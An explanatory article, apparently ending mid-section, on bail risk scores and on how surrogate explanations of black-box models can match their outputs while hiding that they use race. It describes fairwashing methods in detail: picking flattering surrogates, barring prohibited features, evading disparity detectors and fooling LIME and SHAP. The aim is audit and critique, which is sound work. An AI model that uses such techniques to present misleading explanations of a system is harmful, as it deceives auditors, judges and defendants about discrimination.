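# Misleading explanations of risk scores in bail decisions

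## Bail decisions, risk scores and explanations

A bail decision determines whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home. In many American courts, the judge has a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. The score comes from a risk assessment tool, a formula or questionnaire that researchers derived from the records of earlier defendants. Some tools have published formulas, but others are black boxes, meaning that users cannot see how they work because the formula is secret or too complex to follow. People evaluating a black box depend on an after-the-fact explanation of why the model produces its outputs. That explanation can match the model in nearly every case and still leave out what the model relies on, leading a reader to approve a tool they would have rejected if they had seen the formula.

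### What the judge decides, and how fast

Depending on the state, a judge, magistrate, hearing officer or justice of the peace may decide bail. The mildest order is release on the defendant's own recognizance, which means the defendant promises to return to court. The official can also add conditions such as regular check-ins or a GPS monitor, require money as security, or order detention. Requiring money often has the same effect as ordering detention. In Philadelphia, 40% of defendants whose bail was $500 stayed in jail, according to figures cited in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026).

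No court has found the defendant guilty yet, so a bail order cannot serve as punishment. The R Street Institute, in *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), gives two legitimate purposes: making sure that the person returns to court and, where the facts support it, protecting the public. Lawyers shorten these to flight and danger. Risk assessment tools predict slightly different outcomes, namely missed hearings and new arrests. A missed hearing counts as a failure whether the defendant fled the state or forgot the date, and a new arrest counts whether or not anyone was in danger.

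Bail hearings are short. In Harris County, Texas, whose misdemeanour bail practice a federal court examined in 2017, up to 45 people in a row went before a hearing officer by video for one or two minutes each. Smith reports that they almost never had a lawyer and that officials often told them not to speak. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed bail hearings in four Illinois counties in June 2022 and found that nearly all lasted between four and six minutes. Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023, and in the following months, hearings in which the prosecutor asked for detention had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county. Before the change, judges in the four counties gave no reasons for between 49% and 88% of their decisions. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, the judges who did give case-specific reasons most often mentioned the defendant's risk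 scores and probation or parole status. A judge with five minutes has little opportunity to question a score, and much depends on the hearing's result. Smith cites research by Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson which found that detention before trial makes a guilty plea 25% more likely, for reasons unrelated to guilt.

### How a score reaches the judge

In California, each local court contracts with an outside agency, typically the county probation department, whose staff complete the assessment and send the court a report. The report contains the score and other material, such as the defendant's criminal history or a summary of the arresting officer's statement of probable cause, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). State law generally requires a first court appearance within 48 hours of arrest, excluding Sundays and holidays.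 In 35 of the 58 counties a judge can decide before that hearing, and 19 courts receive the report automatically as soon as it is complete. Agencies produced 191,381 reports in the year to June 2025, excluding Los Angeles. In Oklahoma, many people wait more than a week for a first appearance, according to *Why People Sit in Jail for Days Before Their First Bail Hearing* by The Bail Project, which campaigns on the issue.

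### The Public Safety Assessment

Thirty-seven California counties use, or are moving to, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases. It uses nine factors, all available from records without an interview, and produces three results: a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, a score from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports the tool, publishes every point value in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can work out the scores for a case.

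Daniel is an invented defendant. He is 21, and police have arrested him for shoplifting. He already has one pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction, for which he served no time. He missed one hearing last year.

| Factor | Daniel | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
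| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearings, earlier | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

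The table also shows what would have changed the result. If Daniel had been 23, he would have scored 4 for a new arrest instead of 5. Without the pending charge, he would have scored 3 for a new arrest but still 4 for failure to appear. The PSA is an interpretable model, simple enough to read directly, so it needs no separate explanation. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must print all nine factor results and the three scores on every report, and staff must not calculate the scores by hand, because people make mistakes.

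Even when the formula is published, judges still have much to interpret, because the scores describe groups. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, followed 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found that 90% of defendants in the lowest category for missing court appeared as required, against 48.5% in the highest. Each court system also uses a local policy, the Release Conditions Matrix, to match scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* makes this matrix a precondition for adopting the tool. If Daniel's report recommends weekly check-ins, the point table explains his scores of 4 and 5, but the check-ins come from the matrix, so a full explanation would have to cover both.

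### COMPAS and its three risk scales

COMPAS is a commercial product of Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. It is a large family of scales, and an agency can choose the ones it wants. Staff complete it from interviews, official records and questionnaires that the defendant answers, according to Equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments*. Northpointe's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes three scales that predict future conduct:

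- Pretrial Release Risk concerns failure to appear and new felony arrests while the defendant is on pretrial release.
- General Recidivism Risk concerns any new offence within two years of the assessment. Its main inputs are criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.
- Violent Recidivism Risk concerns new violent offences. Its inputs are history of violence, history of non-compliance, problems with work or education, current age and age at first arrest.

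Only Pretrial Release Risk addresses the question before a bail judge, but research and commentary often do not distinguish clearly between the three scales. In a table comparing COMPAS with the PSA, the R Street Institute (2023) lists only recidivism as what COMPAS predicts. The public dispute that the news organisation ProPublica started in 2016 was also about recidivism scores. Evidence that one scale is inaccurate or unfair, or has some hidden input, does not apply to the others without further work.

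What exactly is secret about the pretrial scale is set out in Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019), which covers the scale's second version. The raw score is a weighted sum:

raw score = a + w₁ × (pending charges) + … + w₈ × (employment status)

The other six inputs are the type of offence, past jail sentences of more than 30 days, missed hearings, arrests while on release, history of drug abuse, and length of time in the community. The company published this list but withheld the constant and the eight weights from the public. It told Stanford that licensed users and "stakeholders" could have them. An outsider could therefore fill in every line of Daniel's form without knowing whether his missed hearing mattered more than his lack of a job.

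The scale's accuracy was modest. The developers' corrected estimate for this version was an AUC of 0.673, which means that if one defendant who failed on release and one who did not are picked at random, the scale ranks the one who failed as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Equivant knew of no published study of the scale beyond its own development work.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are easy to misread. Each score is a decile rank within a comparison group that the agency selects. A 7 places a defendant above roughly 60% of that group and below roughly 30%. The score is not a probability, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* warns that a low rank would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence if the comparison group consisted of highly violent offenders.

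### Which tools courts use in 2026

All 58 California courts use a pretrial tool. Besides the 37 counties with the PSA, the Judicial Council of California lists ten with the Ohio Risk Assessment System, ten with versions of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, and one with a revised California Pretrial Assessment. Northpointe designed the original California Pretrial Assessment, which adds up seven items without weighting them, to replace its weighted pretrial scale. Two California counties were still using the weighted scale in 2019. In New Mexico, the PSA had reached 12 of the 13 judicial districts by December 2025. *About Risk Assessment*, an undated list from the National Center for State Courts, shows that federal courts have their own instrument, the Pretrial Risk Assessment, and that COMPAS is in use in New York.

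National counts are older. Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, based on research from around 2019 and 2020, found COMPAS in 11 counties with 4.3 million residents, and the PSA in five whole states and 59 other counties with 56.3 million residents in total. Secret weights therefore seem to play a smaller part in bail than the fame of COMPAS suggests. Professional opinion has also moved against them. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the national association of pretrial services agencies (NAPSA), recommends tools that are transparent, not-for-profit and locally validated. Equivant now advertises a revised COMPAS with simple additive scoring.

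### Explaining a black box

Suppose that Daniel's county had bought something quite different, a complex machine-learning model that sorts defendants into "risky" and "not risky", and that the model rates him risky. Nobody in the courthouse can read it. An analyst therefore builds a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box, and presents it as the explanation:

*If a defendant has a pending charge and has missed a hearing in the past two years, then risky. Otherwise, not risky.*

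This is a global explanation, since it describes how the model treats everyone. To test the imitation, the analyst runs both models on 1,000 past defendants and finds the same output for 930 of them, so the surrogate has a fidelity of 93%. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020), which also reports the bail experiment with law students, defines fidelity formally. For a black box B and an explanation E, the error L(E, B) is the average disagreement between their outputs over the population of cases, and fidelity is 1 − L(E, B), which doesn't take into account how either model reaches its outputs.

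A local explanation concerns one output. Daniel's might read, "Daniel was rated risky because of a pending charge and a missed hearing. Without the missed hearing, he would have been rated not risky." This could be right about Daniel but a poor guide to the next defendant's rating. The global rule covers all defendants, but it is wrong for 70 people in the analyst's sample, and a judge cannot tell from the rule alone whether it is also wrong for the person in court.

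Now suppose that Daniel is Black and that the hidden model uses race. Race is a protected feature, one that people think the model should not use. Lakkaraju and Bastani call such features "prohibited". They call the features that people expect to find, such as missed hearings, "desired", and put those about which people are indifferent in a third group. If the county's neighbourhoods are segregated, Daniel's postcode is a proxy, a permitted feature that correlates with race closely enough to stand in for it. Neither of the explanations above mentions race or postcode, so a reader of either would think that Daniel's record alone had produced his rating.

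Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading when a user who sees it makes the wrong decision about whether to trust the black-box model. The user may trust a bad model or reject a sound one. To find the correct decision, the researchers show people the actual model and ask whether they trust it. This is practical for an experiment, but if fully informed people would accept an unjust model, an explanation that leads them to accept it does not count as misleading.

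### Who receives an explanation

The official who chooses a tool needs a global explanation, because the choice affects every later defendant. In California, the local court and its pretrial agency make this choice together. Trust, meaning a stated willingness to use the model, is at stake at this point.

A judge hearing Daniel's case has more use for a local explanation, because the judge has to decide how much to rely on this score for him. Reliance is different from trust, since a judge can trust the tool in general but depart from it for Daniel, or distrust it but follow it anyway because there are many cases to hear. Whether to release Daniel is a separate decision, since the score is only one of the things the judge considers.

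Daniel's lawyer, if he has one, reads the same local explanation looking for something to contest. A clerk may have recorded a hearing Daniel attended as one he missed. Under the PSA, the lawyer can show that correcting this mistake lowers Daniel's failure-to-appear score from 4 to 3 and his new-arrest score from 5 to 4. With a secret formula, the lawyer can correct the entry but cannot work out how the correction affects the scores.

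An auditor has the least reason to accept an explanation unchecked, because the auditor's job is to test it against the model. Testing requires access to the model or at least its outputs, and sometimes even more basic facts are unavailable. When Stanford researchers asked where the COMPAS pretrial scale was in use, Equivant replied that its contracts prohibited it from naming its customers.

### Three sources of deception

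An accurate explanation can still deceive a recipient who misreads it. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a hypothetical man of 51 with five past arrests for violent or weapons offences. He ranks 3 out of 10 on Violent Recidivism Risk because he is older, was 33 at his first arrest and has no record of non-compliance. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would rank 8. A judge who is correctly told that history of violence is one of the inputs could easily take the 3 as evidence of a nonviolent past.

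An analyst can also produce a misleading explanation through carelessness, by running standard software that searches for the surrogate with the highest fidelity and not checking which features the result omits. Lakkaraju and Bastani point out that several surrogates can closely match the same black box yet look quite different from one another. One might use Daniel's postcode and another only his missed hearing, and the analyst may report whichever one the software returns.

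Explanations can also mislead by design. Someone who wants the county to keep its model can pick the surrogate that looks best, or instruct the software to leave race out of the explanation. This is called fairwashing, giving a false impression that a model is fair. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately produced misleading explanations with an algorithm that bars prohibited features from the explanation and rewards including desired ones.

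The researchers built both the model and its explanations for an experiment, and the people who judged them were not deciding anyone's bail, so the work cannot establish whether a court has ever received a deliberately manipulated explanation. The tools described above also do not ordinarily come with a surrogate model. A PSA report lists factors and scores, and COMPAS software draws a bar chart. The evidence on deliberate manipulation is experimental and concerns what could happen if courts came to rely on surrogates. Even then, intent would be hard to prove, because an honest analyst and a dishonest one can produce the same list of rules.

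## How an explanation can match a model and hide what drives it

The usual evidence that a surrogate describes a model is its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the model's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, cites work from 1995 onwards that tests surrogates this way. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may not show what the model relies on. If other features carry nearly the same information as race, a surrogate can leave race out and lose almost no fidelity. Hiding a gap between racial groups in the model's outputs is harder, because the surrogate would have to disagree with the model about many people.

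### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is 1 − L(E, B), where the error L(E, B) is the share of defendants whom the surrogate explanation E and the black box B label differently. It can be high even when the surrogate fails on the cases that matter most. If a model labels only 50 of 1,000 defendants risky, a surrogate that labels nobody risky agrees with it on the other 950 and has a fidelity of 95%, yet it is wrong about everyone the model would flag. For such lopsided data, *Unifying VXAI* describes calculating fidelity separately for each label, which here gives 100% for "not risky" and 0% for "risky".

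Fidelity can also differ between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured this on four datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). On records of law students taking the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was as much as 21 points below the average. On records of 6,150 defendants, the difference between the two racial groups was never more than 2.4 points. People want explanations to be short, but shorter explanations often made the differences larger on the datasets where the researchers varied the number of features.

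### When an explanation counts as misleading

An explanation E of a black box B is misleading when O(E) ≠ O\*(B), where O(E) is 1 if a person who sees E trusts the black box and 0 if not, and O\*(B) is 1 if trusting it is correct and 0 if not. In the bail experiment, 9.1% of the law students who saw the model itself trusted it, compared with 88% of those who saw its most favourable explanation.

Lakkaraju and Bastani needed a rule that predicts whether people will accept an explanation, so that they could prove results before running a study. They assumed that a person accepts an explanation if it includes the desired features, includes no prohibited feature, and has an error no higher than some tolerance, ε₊. They judged the black box only by its features. An explanation is "potentially misleading" if it passes when the model fails, and only a study with real readers can show whether it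 actually misleads them.

The rule assumes a reader who scans the list for forbidden words. A list with "postcode" in place of "race" would not reassure a lawyer who knows that postcodes correlate with race in her city. The theorems therefore describe which explanations can mislead a fairly unsuspicious reader.

### Perfect fidelity without the feature the model uses

The first theorem states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. Its proof is a single example with two numerical features, a desired one, x₁, and a prohibited one, x₂. The values of x₁ follow a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The two models are:

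B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The black box uses only the prohibited feature, and the explanation mentions only the desired one. Because the two features are always equal, the outputs always match, so L(E, B) = 0 and fidelity is 100%. Testing more people from the same population would not reveal the difference, because the two features are equal for them too.

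In a hypothetical county, every Black defendant has a missed hearing on file and no white defendant does. The model uses only race and the surrogate uses only missed hearings, so they give every past defendant the same label. Daniel, a Black defendant, has one missed hearing on file, and his lawyer proves that he attended it and a clerk recorded it wrongly. The surrogate predicts that correcting the record will change his label from "risky" to "not risky", but the model's label stays the same. The fidelity score didn't reflect this difference because the data included no Black defendants without a missed hearing.

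### What leaving race out costs in fidelity

Real features are not perfectly correlated, so the second theorem covers the general case. It compares the black box with four other models. A model is "acceptable" if it includes the desired features and none of the prohibited ones.

| Symbol | Model |
|---|---|
| B | The black box, which uses race |
| E | The best simple explanation of B, free to use any feature |
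| B₊ | The acceptable model closest to B, however complex |
| E′ | The best simple explanation of B₊, free to use any feature |
| E₊ | The best simple explanation of B₊ that is also acceptable |

Two quantities measure the error that the restrictions add. The restriction error, ε_R = L(B₊, B), is the share of defendants whose labels change when the model may not use race but can be arbitrarily complex. It is small if the other features can substitute for race. The acceptable relative error, ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), is the extra error from requiring the explanation of B₊ to be acceptable too. It should also be small, because B₊ does not use race, so using race should do little to make an explanation of it more accurate. The published paper prints the two terms of ε_A in the opposite order, which would make ε_A zero or negative. The proof requires the order given here.

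The proof rests on one fact about disagreement. If two models give a defendant different labels, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. The error between two models therefore cannot exceed the sum of their errors against a third. The bound follows in four steps:

1. L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R, taking B₊ as the third model.
2. L(E₊, B₊) = L(E′, B₊) + ε_A, by the definition of ε_A.
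3. L(E′, B₊) ≤ L(E, B₊), because E′ is the best explanation of B₊.
4. L(E, B₊) ≤ L(E, B) + ε_R, taking B as the third model.

Together these give

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

Suppose the best unrestricted explanation is wrong about 1% of defendants, leaving out race changes 3% of labels, and the acceptability requirement adds 1%. The bound is 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.08, so an acceptable-looking explanation exists with fidelity of at least 92%. It would satisfy a reader who insists on 90%. We can't tell from the theorem whether a reader who insists on 95% would be safe.

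If race carries information that nothing else in the file does, the guarantee weakens quickly. With ε_R at 0.25, the bound is 0.52, which guarantees a fidelity of only 48%. In that case people would probably notice the omission of race, because any acceptable surrogate is itself a model without race and cannot match B more closely than B₊ does. Its error is therefore at least ε_R, so its fidelity is at most 75%.

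The same reasoning indicates how redundant race was in the bail study. A surrogate that could use race and gender matched the model for 98.9% of defendants, and one that could use neither matched it for 98.2%, so leaving both features out lowered the match by only 0.7 percentage points. Since the second surrogate's error was 1.8%, ε_R cannot have been larger than that. Such redundancy may not be unusual. Balagopalan and colleagues tried to predict people's race or sex from the other features in their four datasets, including the defendants' records, and did clearly better than chance in every one. A surrogate can match the model even without identifying a defendant's race, because it only has to reproduce the model's labels.

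### Hiding a disparity is harder than hiding a feature

A model can use race and produce similar results for Black and white defendants, or ignore race and produce very different ones. Measuring the disparity in a model's outputs therefore doesn't show whether the model uses race. One simple measure of disparity is the gap between the shares of Black and white defendants that the model labels risky.

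Balagopalan and colleagues proved a theorem connecting this gap to fidelity. Each defendant gets a score of +1 if only the surrogate labels them risky, −1 if only the model does, and 0 if the two agree. The surrogate's gap minus the model's gap equals the average score in one group minus the average score in the other.

If the two models disagree about a share d₁ of one group and d₂ of the other, the surrogate can misstate the gap by at most d₁ + d₂, because no group's average score can be further from zero than its share of disagreements. If the groups are equal in size, the overall disagreement rate (1 − fidelity) is half of d₁ + d₂, so the misstatement is at most 2 × (1 − fidelity).

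In a hypothetical example, a model labels 300 of 500 defendants risky in group 1 and 150 of 500 in group 2. Someone who wants to make the gap look smaller builds a surrogate that changes 50 labels in group 1 from "risky" to "not risky" and 50 in group 2 from "not risky" to "risky". For comparison, a carelessly built surrogate gets 10% of the "risky" labels and 10% of the "not risky" labels wrong in both groups.

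| | Risky in group 1 | Risky in group 2 | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 300 (60%) | 150 (30%) | 30 points | – |
| Manipulated surrogate | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) | 10 points | 90% |
| Careless surrogate | 290 (58%) | 170 (34%) | 24 points | 90% |

The manipulated surrogate reaches the limit of 2 × 10 = 20 points. The careless one also understates the gap, though unintentionally. *Washing The Unwashable*, by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, proves that any imperfect surrogate with the same error rates in both groups shows a smaller gap than the model's. On the defendants' records, the unmanipulated global surrogates that Balagopalan and colleagues built had average errors that differed by 0.5 to 1.4 points between the racial groups. By their theorem, those surrogates misstated the gap by about that much.

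The bail study's explanation could completely hide the model's use of race, but at 98.2% fidelity it could hide at most 3.6 points of the disparity between groups of equal size. The limit is higher when the groups differ in size, because all the disagreements between the explanation and the model could fall in the smaller group. If that group made up a quarter of defendants, the limit would be 7.2 points. The limit is higher still for measures that cover only some defendants, such as the rate of false alarms among people who were never rearrested, because the disagreements may cluster there.

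A reader of the bail study's explanation would still not have noticed the disparity, because a list of rules does not show how many people of each race the rules apply to. Anyone with the model's outputs and the defendants' races can count this without an explanation.

### Is race redundant if other features can replace it?

A defender of the model can argue that if a surrogate without race gives 98.2% of defendants the same label as the model, then race adds almost nothing, and an explanation without it leaves out almost nothing. If the county had used the surrogate instead of the model, nearly the same people would have gone to jail.

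The objection is right about outcomes, since someone who rejects the model only because of whom it sends to jail has nearly as much reason to reject the surrogate. But people also ask for an explanation to learn what they could change or contest, and here the objection fails. When features are correlated, an explanation method can credit the features the model uses or all the features that carry the relevant information. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the second approach for scientific discovery, for instance in biology, and the first for loan applicants, who want to know why the model made its prediction. In the paper's experiments, explanations that were true to the model were a better guide to changing the prediction. Daniel's lawyer is in the same position as the loan applicants. She corrected the record that the explanation named, but the correction had no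 effect.

The legal position can also depend on what the model uses. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes a feature's capacity to stand in for a protected trait from a model's use of that feature. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that this distinction marks the line between direct and indirect discrimination, since many features have this capacity without the model using it. A surrogate that reproduces the labels from postcodes demonstrates the capacity of postcodes, but it doesn't show whether the model itself uses postcodes, race or both.

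The access needed to test whether a model uses race depends on whether race is one of its inputs. If it is, an outsider who can run the model can change only that input and see whether the label changes. If the model instead infers race from postcodes, there is no such input to change. A correlation between labels and race does not prove that the model makes this inference, because harmless features can produce the same correlation. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore examines the program itself for an intermediate calculation that stands in for race.

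Redundancy also depends on the population. If a neighbourhood changes or the police patrol different streets, postcodes may stop tracking race, and the surrogate's predictions will begin to differ from the model's. A fidelity score calculated on last year's defendants does not measure this later difference. Even on the bail study's own data, the explanation without race was wrong about 18 in every 1,000 defendants.

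### Fairwashing on the ProPublica data

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company whose customers complain of unfair decisions and demand an explanation. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that agree with the model but show a smaller gap between groups. It produces dozens of these lists, and the company can choose the one that suits it.

For their criminal justice test, the researchers trained their own black box instead of testing COMPAS. They used ProPublica's records of 6,167 offenders in Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years, and the black box had a racial gap of 17 points among the people demanding an explanation. The best surrogate showed a gap of 8 points, and race fell from the 5th most important feature in the black box to the 13th in the surrogate. But the surrogate's fidelity was only 74.8%, and a reader who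 learned that it disagreed with the black box about one person in four would have good reason to reject it. The program did better on census data about incomes, where it cut the gap between men and women from 13 points to 5.8 at a fidelity of 90.8%.

Local explanations were easier to manipulate, because a local surrogate has to match only one label. The researchers took 285 Black defendants whom the model had rated unfavourably and whose most similar cases showed a racial gap. For every defendant, the program found a list of rules that matched the model's label and at least halved the gap among those similar cases.

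Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the work with several kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. On the ProPublica data, they could at least halve the unfairness while keeping fidelity above 81%. On three commercial and financial datasets, fidelity stayed at 90% or higher. The limit on misstated gaps helps to explain the difference, because it makes larger disparities harder to hide by this method. The ProPublica models had racial gaps of 24 to 28 points. Halving a 24-point gap means misstating it by 12 points, which lowers fidelity by at least 6 points if the groups are equal in size. The credit card models had gaps of only 2 or 3 points, so halving them required little loss of fidelity.

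Comparing a surrogate's errors in each group is a better way to detect manipulation than testing the surrogate on new people. In the 2021 experiments, testing on new people mostly failed because the surrogates had about the same fidelity, and showed about the same small gap, for people outside the group they were built for. In the example with 1,000 defendants, the manipulated surrogate's errors were all in one direction in group 1 and in the opposite direction in group 2, while the careless surrogate made errors at the same rates in both groups.

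Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector on this difference and tested it against a cheat who knows how it works. On the ProPublica data, with a model whose racial gap was 21.4 points, the cheat could still present a surrogate with no gap under a lenient setting. Under a stricter setting, the smallest gap the cheat could show was 10.7 points. However, a stricter setting could also lead an auditor to accuse an honest analyst, because honest surrogates make somewhat uneven errors too. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews the proposed detection methods and concludes that they cannot rule out fairwashing altogether.

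Explanations can be manipulated even when no one picks the surrogate by hand. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that the builder of a biased model can keep widely used explanation software from revealing the bias.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

Fairwashing is possible because a single model has many good imitations. Reoffending itself is hard to predict, and here too, many different formulas work about equally well. Researchers call such a collection of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

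*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 features and informs decisions about parole and the conditions of a sentence. Unlike a bail tool, it assesses people who have already been convicted. Singh and Castillo used the records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative scoring formulas. These had nearly the same accuracy and similar error rates across groups, but the weights on individual features varied widely.

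They then applied all 78 formulas to the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two formulas picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people on average, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. The other people, more than 560, would have received a different prediction from at least one equally defensible formula. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off between the two labels.

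Singh and Castillo stress that the disagreement was limited and far below the theoretical maximum. Earlier studies, including some on the COMPAS data, found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo may have found less because they accepted only formulas in which signs of higher risk never lower the score and error rates are similar across groups, which left fewer ways for the formulas to differ.

If one of the 78 formulas were a black box and another served as its explanation, the fidelity would be about 91% on average, even though nobody built either to imitate the other and their weights can be very different. A surrogate with a fidelity in the low nineties may therefore reveal little about how a model weighs its inputs.

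All 78 formulas are interpretable models, so publishing the one in use would show people how it scored them. But a prisoner near the cut-off would not learn from it that another equally accurate formula would have rated him differently. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the formulas produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the average for single formulas chosen for accuracy alone, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

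## The bail experiment with law students

A surrogate that leaves out race misleads people only if they believe it. They might instead notice the omission, distrust every black box, or not mind a model that uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on law students. They built a bail model that they expected the students to reject, then showed some students the model's rules and others one of three explanations of it. Trust was far higher among those who saw the most appealing explanation than among those who saw the rules. Each group had only about ten students, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The experiment is much weaker evidence about judges than about law students, and it did not measure effects on defendants.

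### The students and the court records

All 47 participants were enrolled in a law school. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the other 31 said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. Lakkaraju and Bastani call them domain experts on this basis but do not mention testing their knowledge. The group included 27 men and 20 women, of whom 25 were white, 15 Asian, five African American and two Hispanic. Five Black students, divided among several groups, are too few to show whether Black and white students reacted differently to a model that singles out Black defendants.

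The model was built from the records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. It did not use COMPAS. Each record has 37 features, which cover demographics, personal circumstances (such as marriage, children and rent), the current charge, and past offences. Defendants count as risky if they fled or committed a new crime after release, so one label combines outcomes that the PSA scores separately. It is impossible to tell from these records how the people whom judges kept in jail would have behaved.

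In the first phase, all 47 students marked which of the 37 features a bail prediction should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender got by far the most votes for omission, while past time in jail and past failures to appear in court got by far the most for inclusion. The researchers therefore treated race and gender as prohibited features and the two items from the criminal record as desired ones. They based the explanations they later tested on the students on these choices.

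### How the researchers built the model and its explanations

The researchers used a program called MUSE, which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) had introduced in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. MUSE writes rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a set of defendants, such as those charged with a felony, and inner rules assign labels within that set. The program works in three steps:

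1. It collects combinations of feature values that occur often in the records. These are the candidate conditions.
2. It scores a set of rules on how often the labels agree with the model's, how many defendants the rules cover, how little the rules overlap, and how short they are.
3. It deletes and swaps rules for as long as the score keeps improving noticeably. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the result is good but not necessarily the best.

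Defendants whom no rule covers get a default label. Where two rules conflict, the more accurate one decides.

Lakkaraju and Bastani removed the prohibited features from the candidates in step 1 and rewarded the desired features in the score in step 2.

The researchers built the black box with the same program, MUSE. It normally imitates a model's labels, but here they gave it the defendants' actual outcomes, so it produced a predictive model. They wanted this model to use race and gender and to ignore past jail time and missed hearings. The model was a short list of readable rules, and was a black box only to the students who did not see them. The comparison depended on the rules being readable, because some students had to be shown how the model worked.

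The researchers built the model on 70% of the records, used 5% for tuning and kept 25%, about 8,000 defendants, for testing. It predicted the right outcome for 83.28% of the test group. They do not report how many of these defendants were risky, which makes this accuracy hard to judge. If 17% were risky, a model that labelled nobody risky would also have been about 83% accurate.

Four of the model's six rules appear below beside four of the eight rules in its most trusted explanation.

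| The model | The explanation |
|---|---|
| Not African American, with a prior felony and an "active" crime status: risky | Charged with a felony, with a missed hearing and at least one prior arrest: risky |
| Not African American, with no prior convictions: not risky | Charged with a misdemeanour, with more than one prior arrest and past time in jail: risky |
| African American, male, and pays no rent: risky | Charged with a misdemeanour, with at most one prior arrest, past time in jail, no children and no house: risky |
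| African American, with no partner at home and no college education: risky | Charged with a misdemeanour, with at most one prior arrest, aged 50 or over, with children and no missed hearings: not risky |
| Anyone whom no rule covers: not risky | Anyone whom no rule covers: not risky |

The model uses criminal records to assess defendants who are not Black. For Black defendants, it uses age, gender, home life, education and wages instead, and the explanation gives no hint of this difference.

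Daniel, the invented defendant, has one pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction, no time served and one missed hearing. Suppose he lives with his parents, pays no rent, and has no partner, children or college education. The two sets of rules can be applied to four versions of him, which differ only in race and in whether prosecutors treat the theft as a felony.

| Daniel's race and charge | The model | The explanation |
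|---|---|---|
| Black, felony | Risky | Risky |
| White, felony | Not risky | Risky |
| Black, misdemeanour | Risky | Not risky |
| White, misdemeanour | Not risky | Not risky |

In the first version the labels match, but a lawyer who read the explanation would blame the missed hearing when the real causes were race, gender and rent. In the second and third versions the labels differ. An explanation that leaves out race must give the Black Daniel and the white Daniel the same label, so it is wrong about one of them whenever the model labels them differently.

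The explanation's reported fidelity is 98.2%, which means about 144 disagreements among 8,000 test defendants. That number is surprisingly low given the printed rules, under which almost every defendant who is not Black, faces a felony charge, and has a missed hearing and an earlier arrest but no earlier felony should produce a disagreement, as the white Daniel does. The figure can be right only if very few defendants fit that description. Lakkaraju and Bastani give no breakdown by race or by label that would show whether this is the case.

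### One question about deployment

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment, which ran online. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to see either the model or one of the three explanations. They warned everyone beforehand that the explanations were only correlational, meaning that a rule could match the model's labels without causing them. The students had no time limit.

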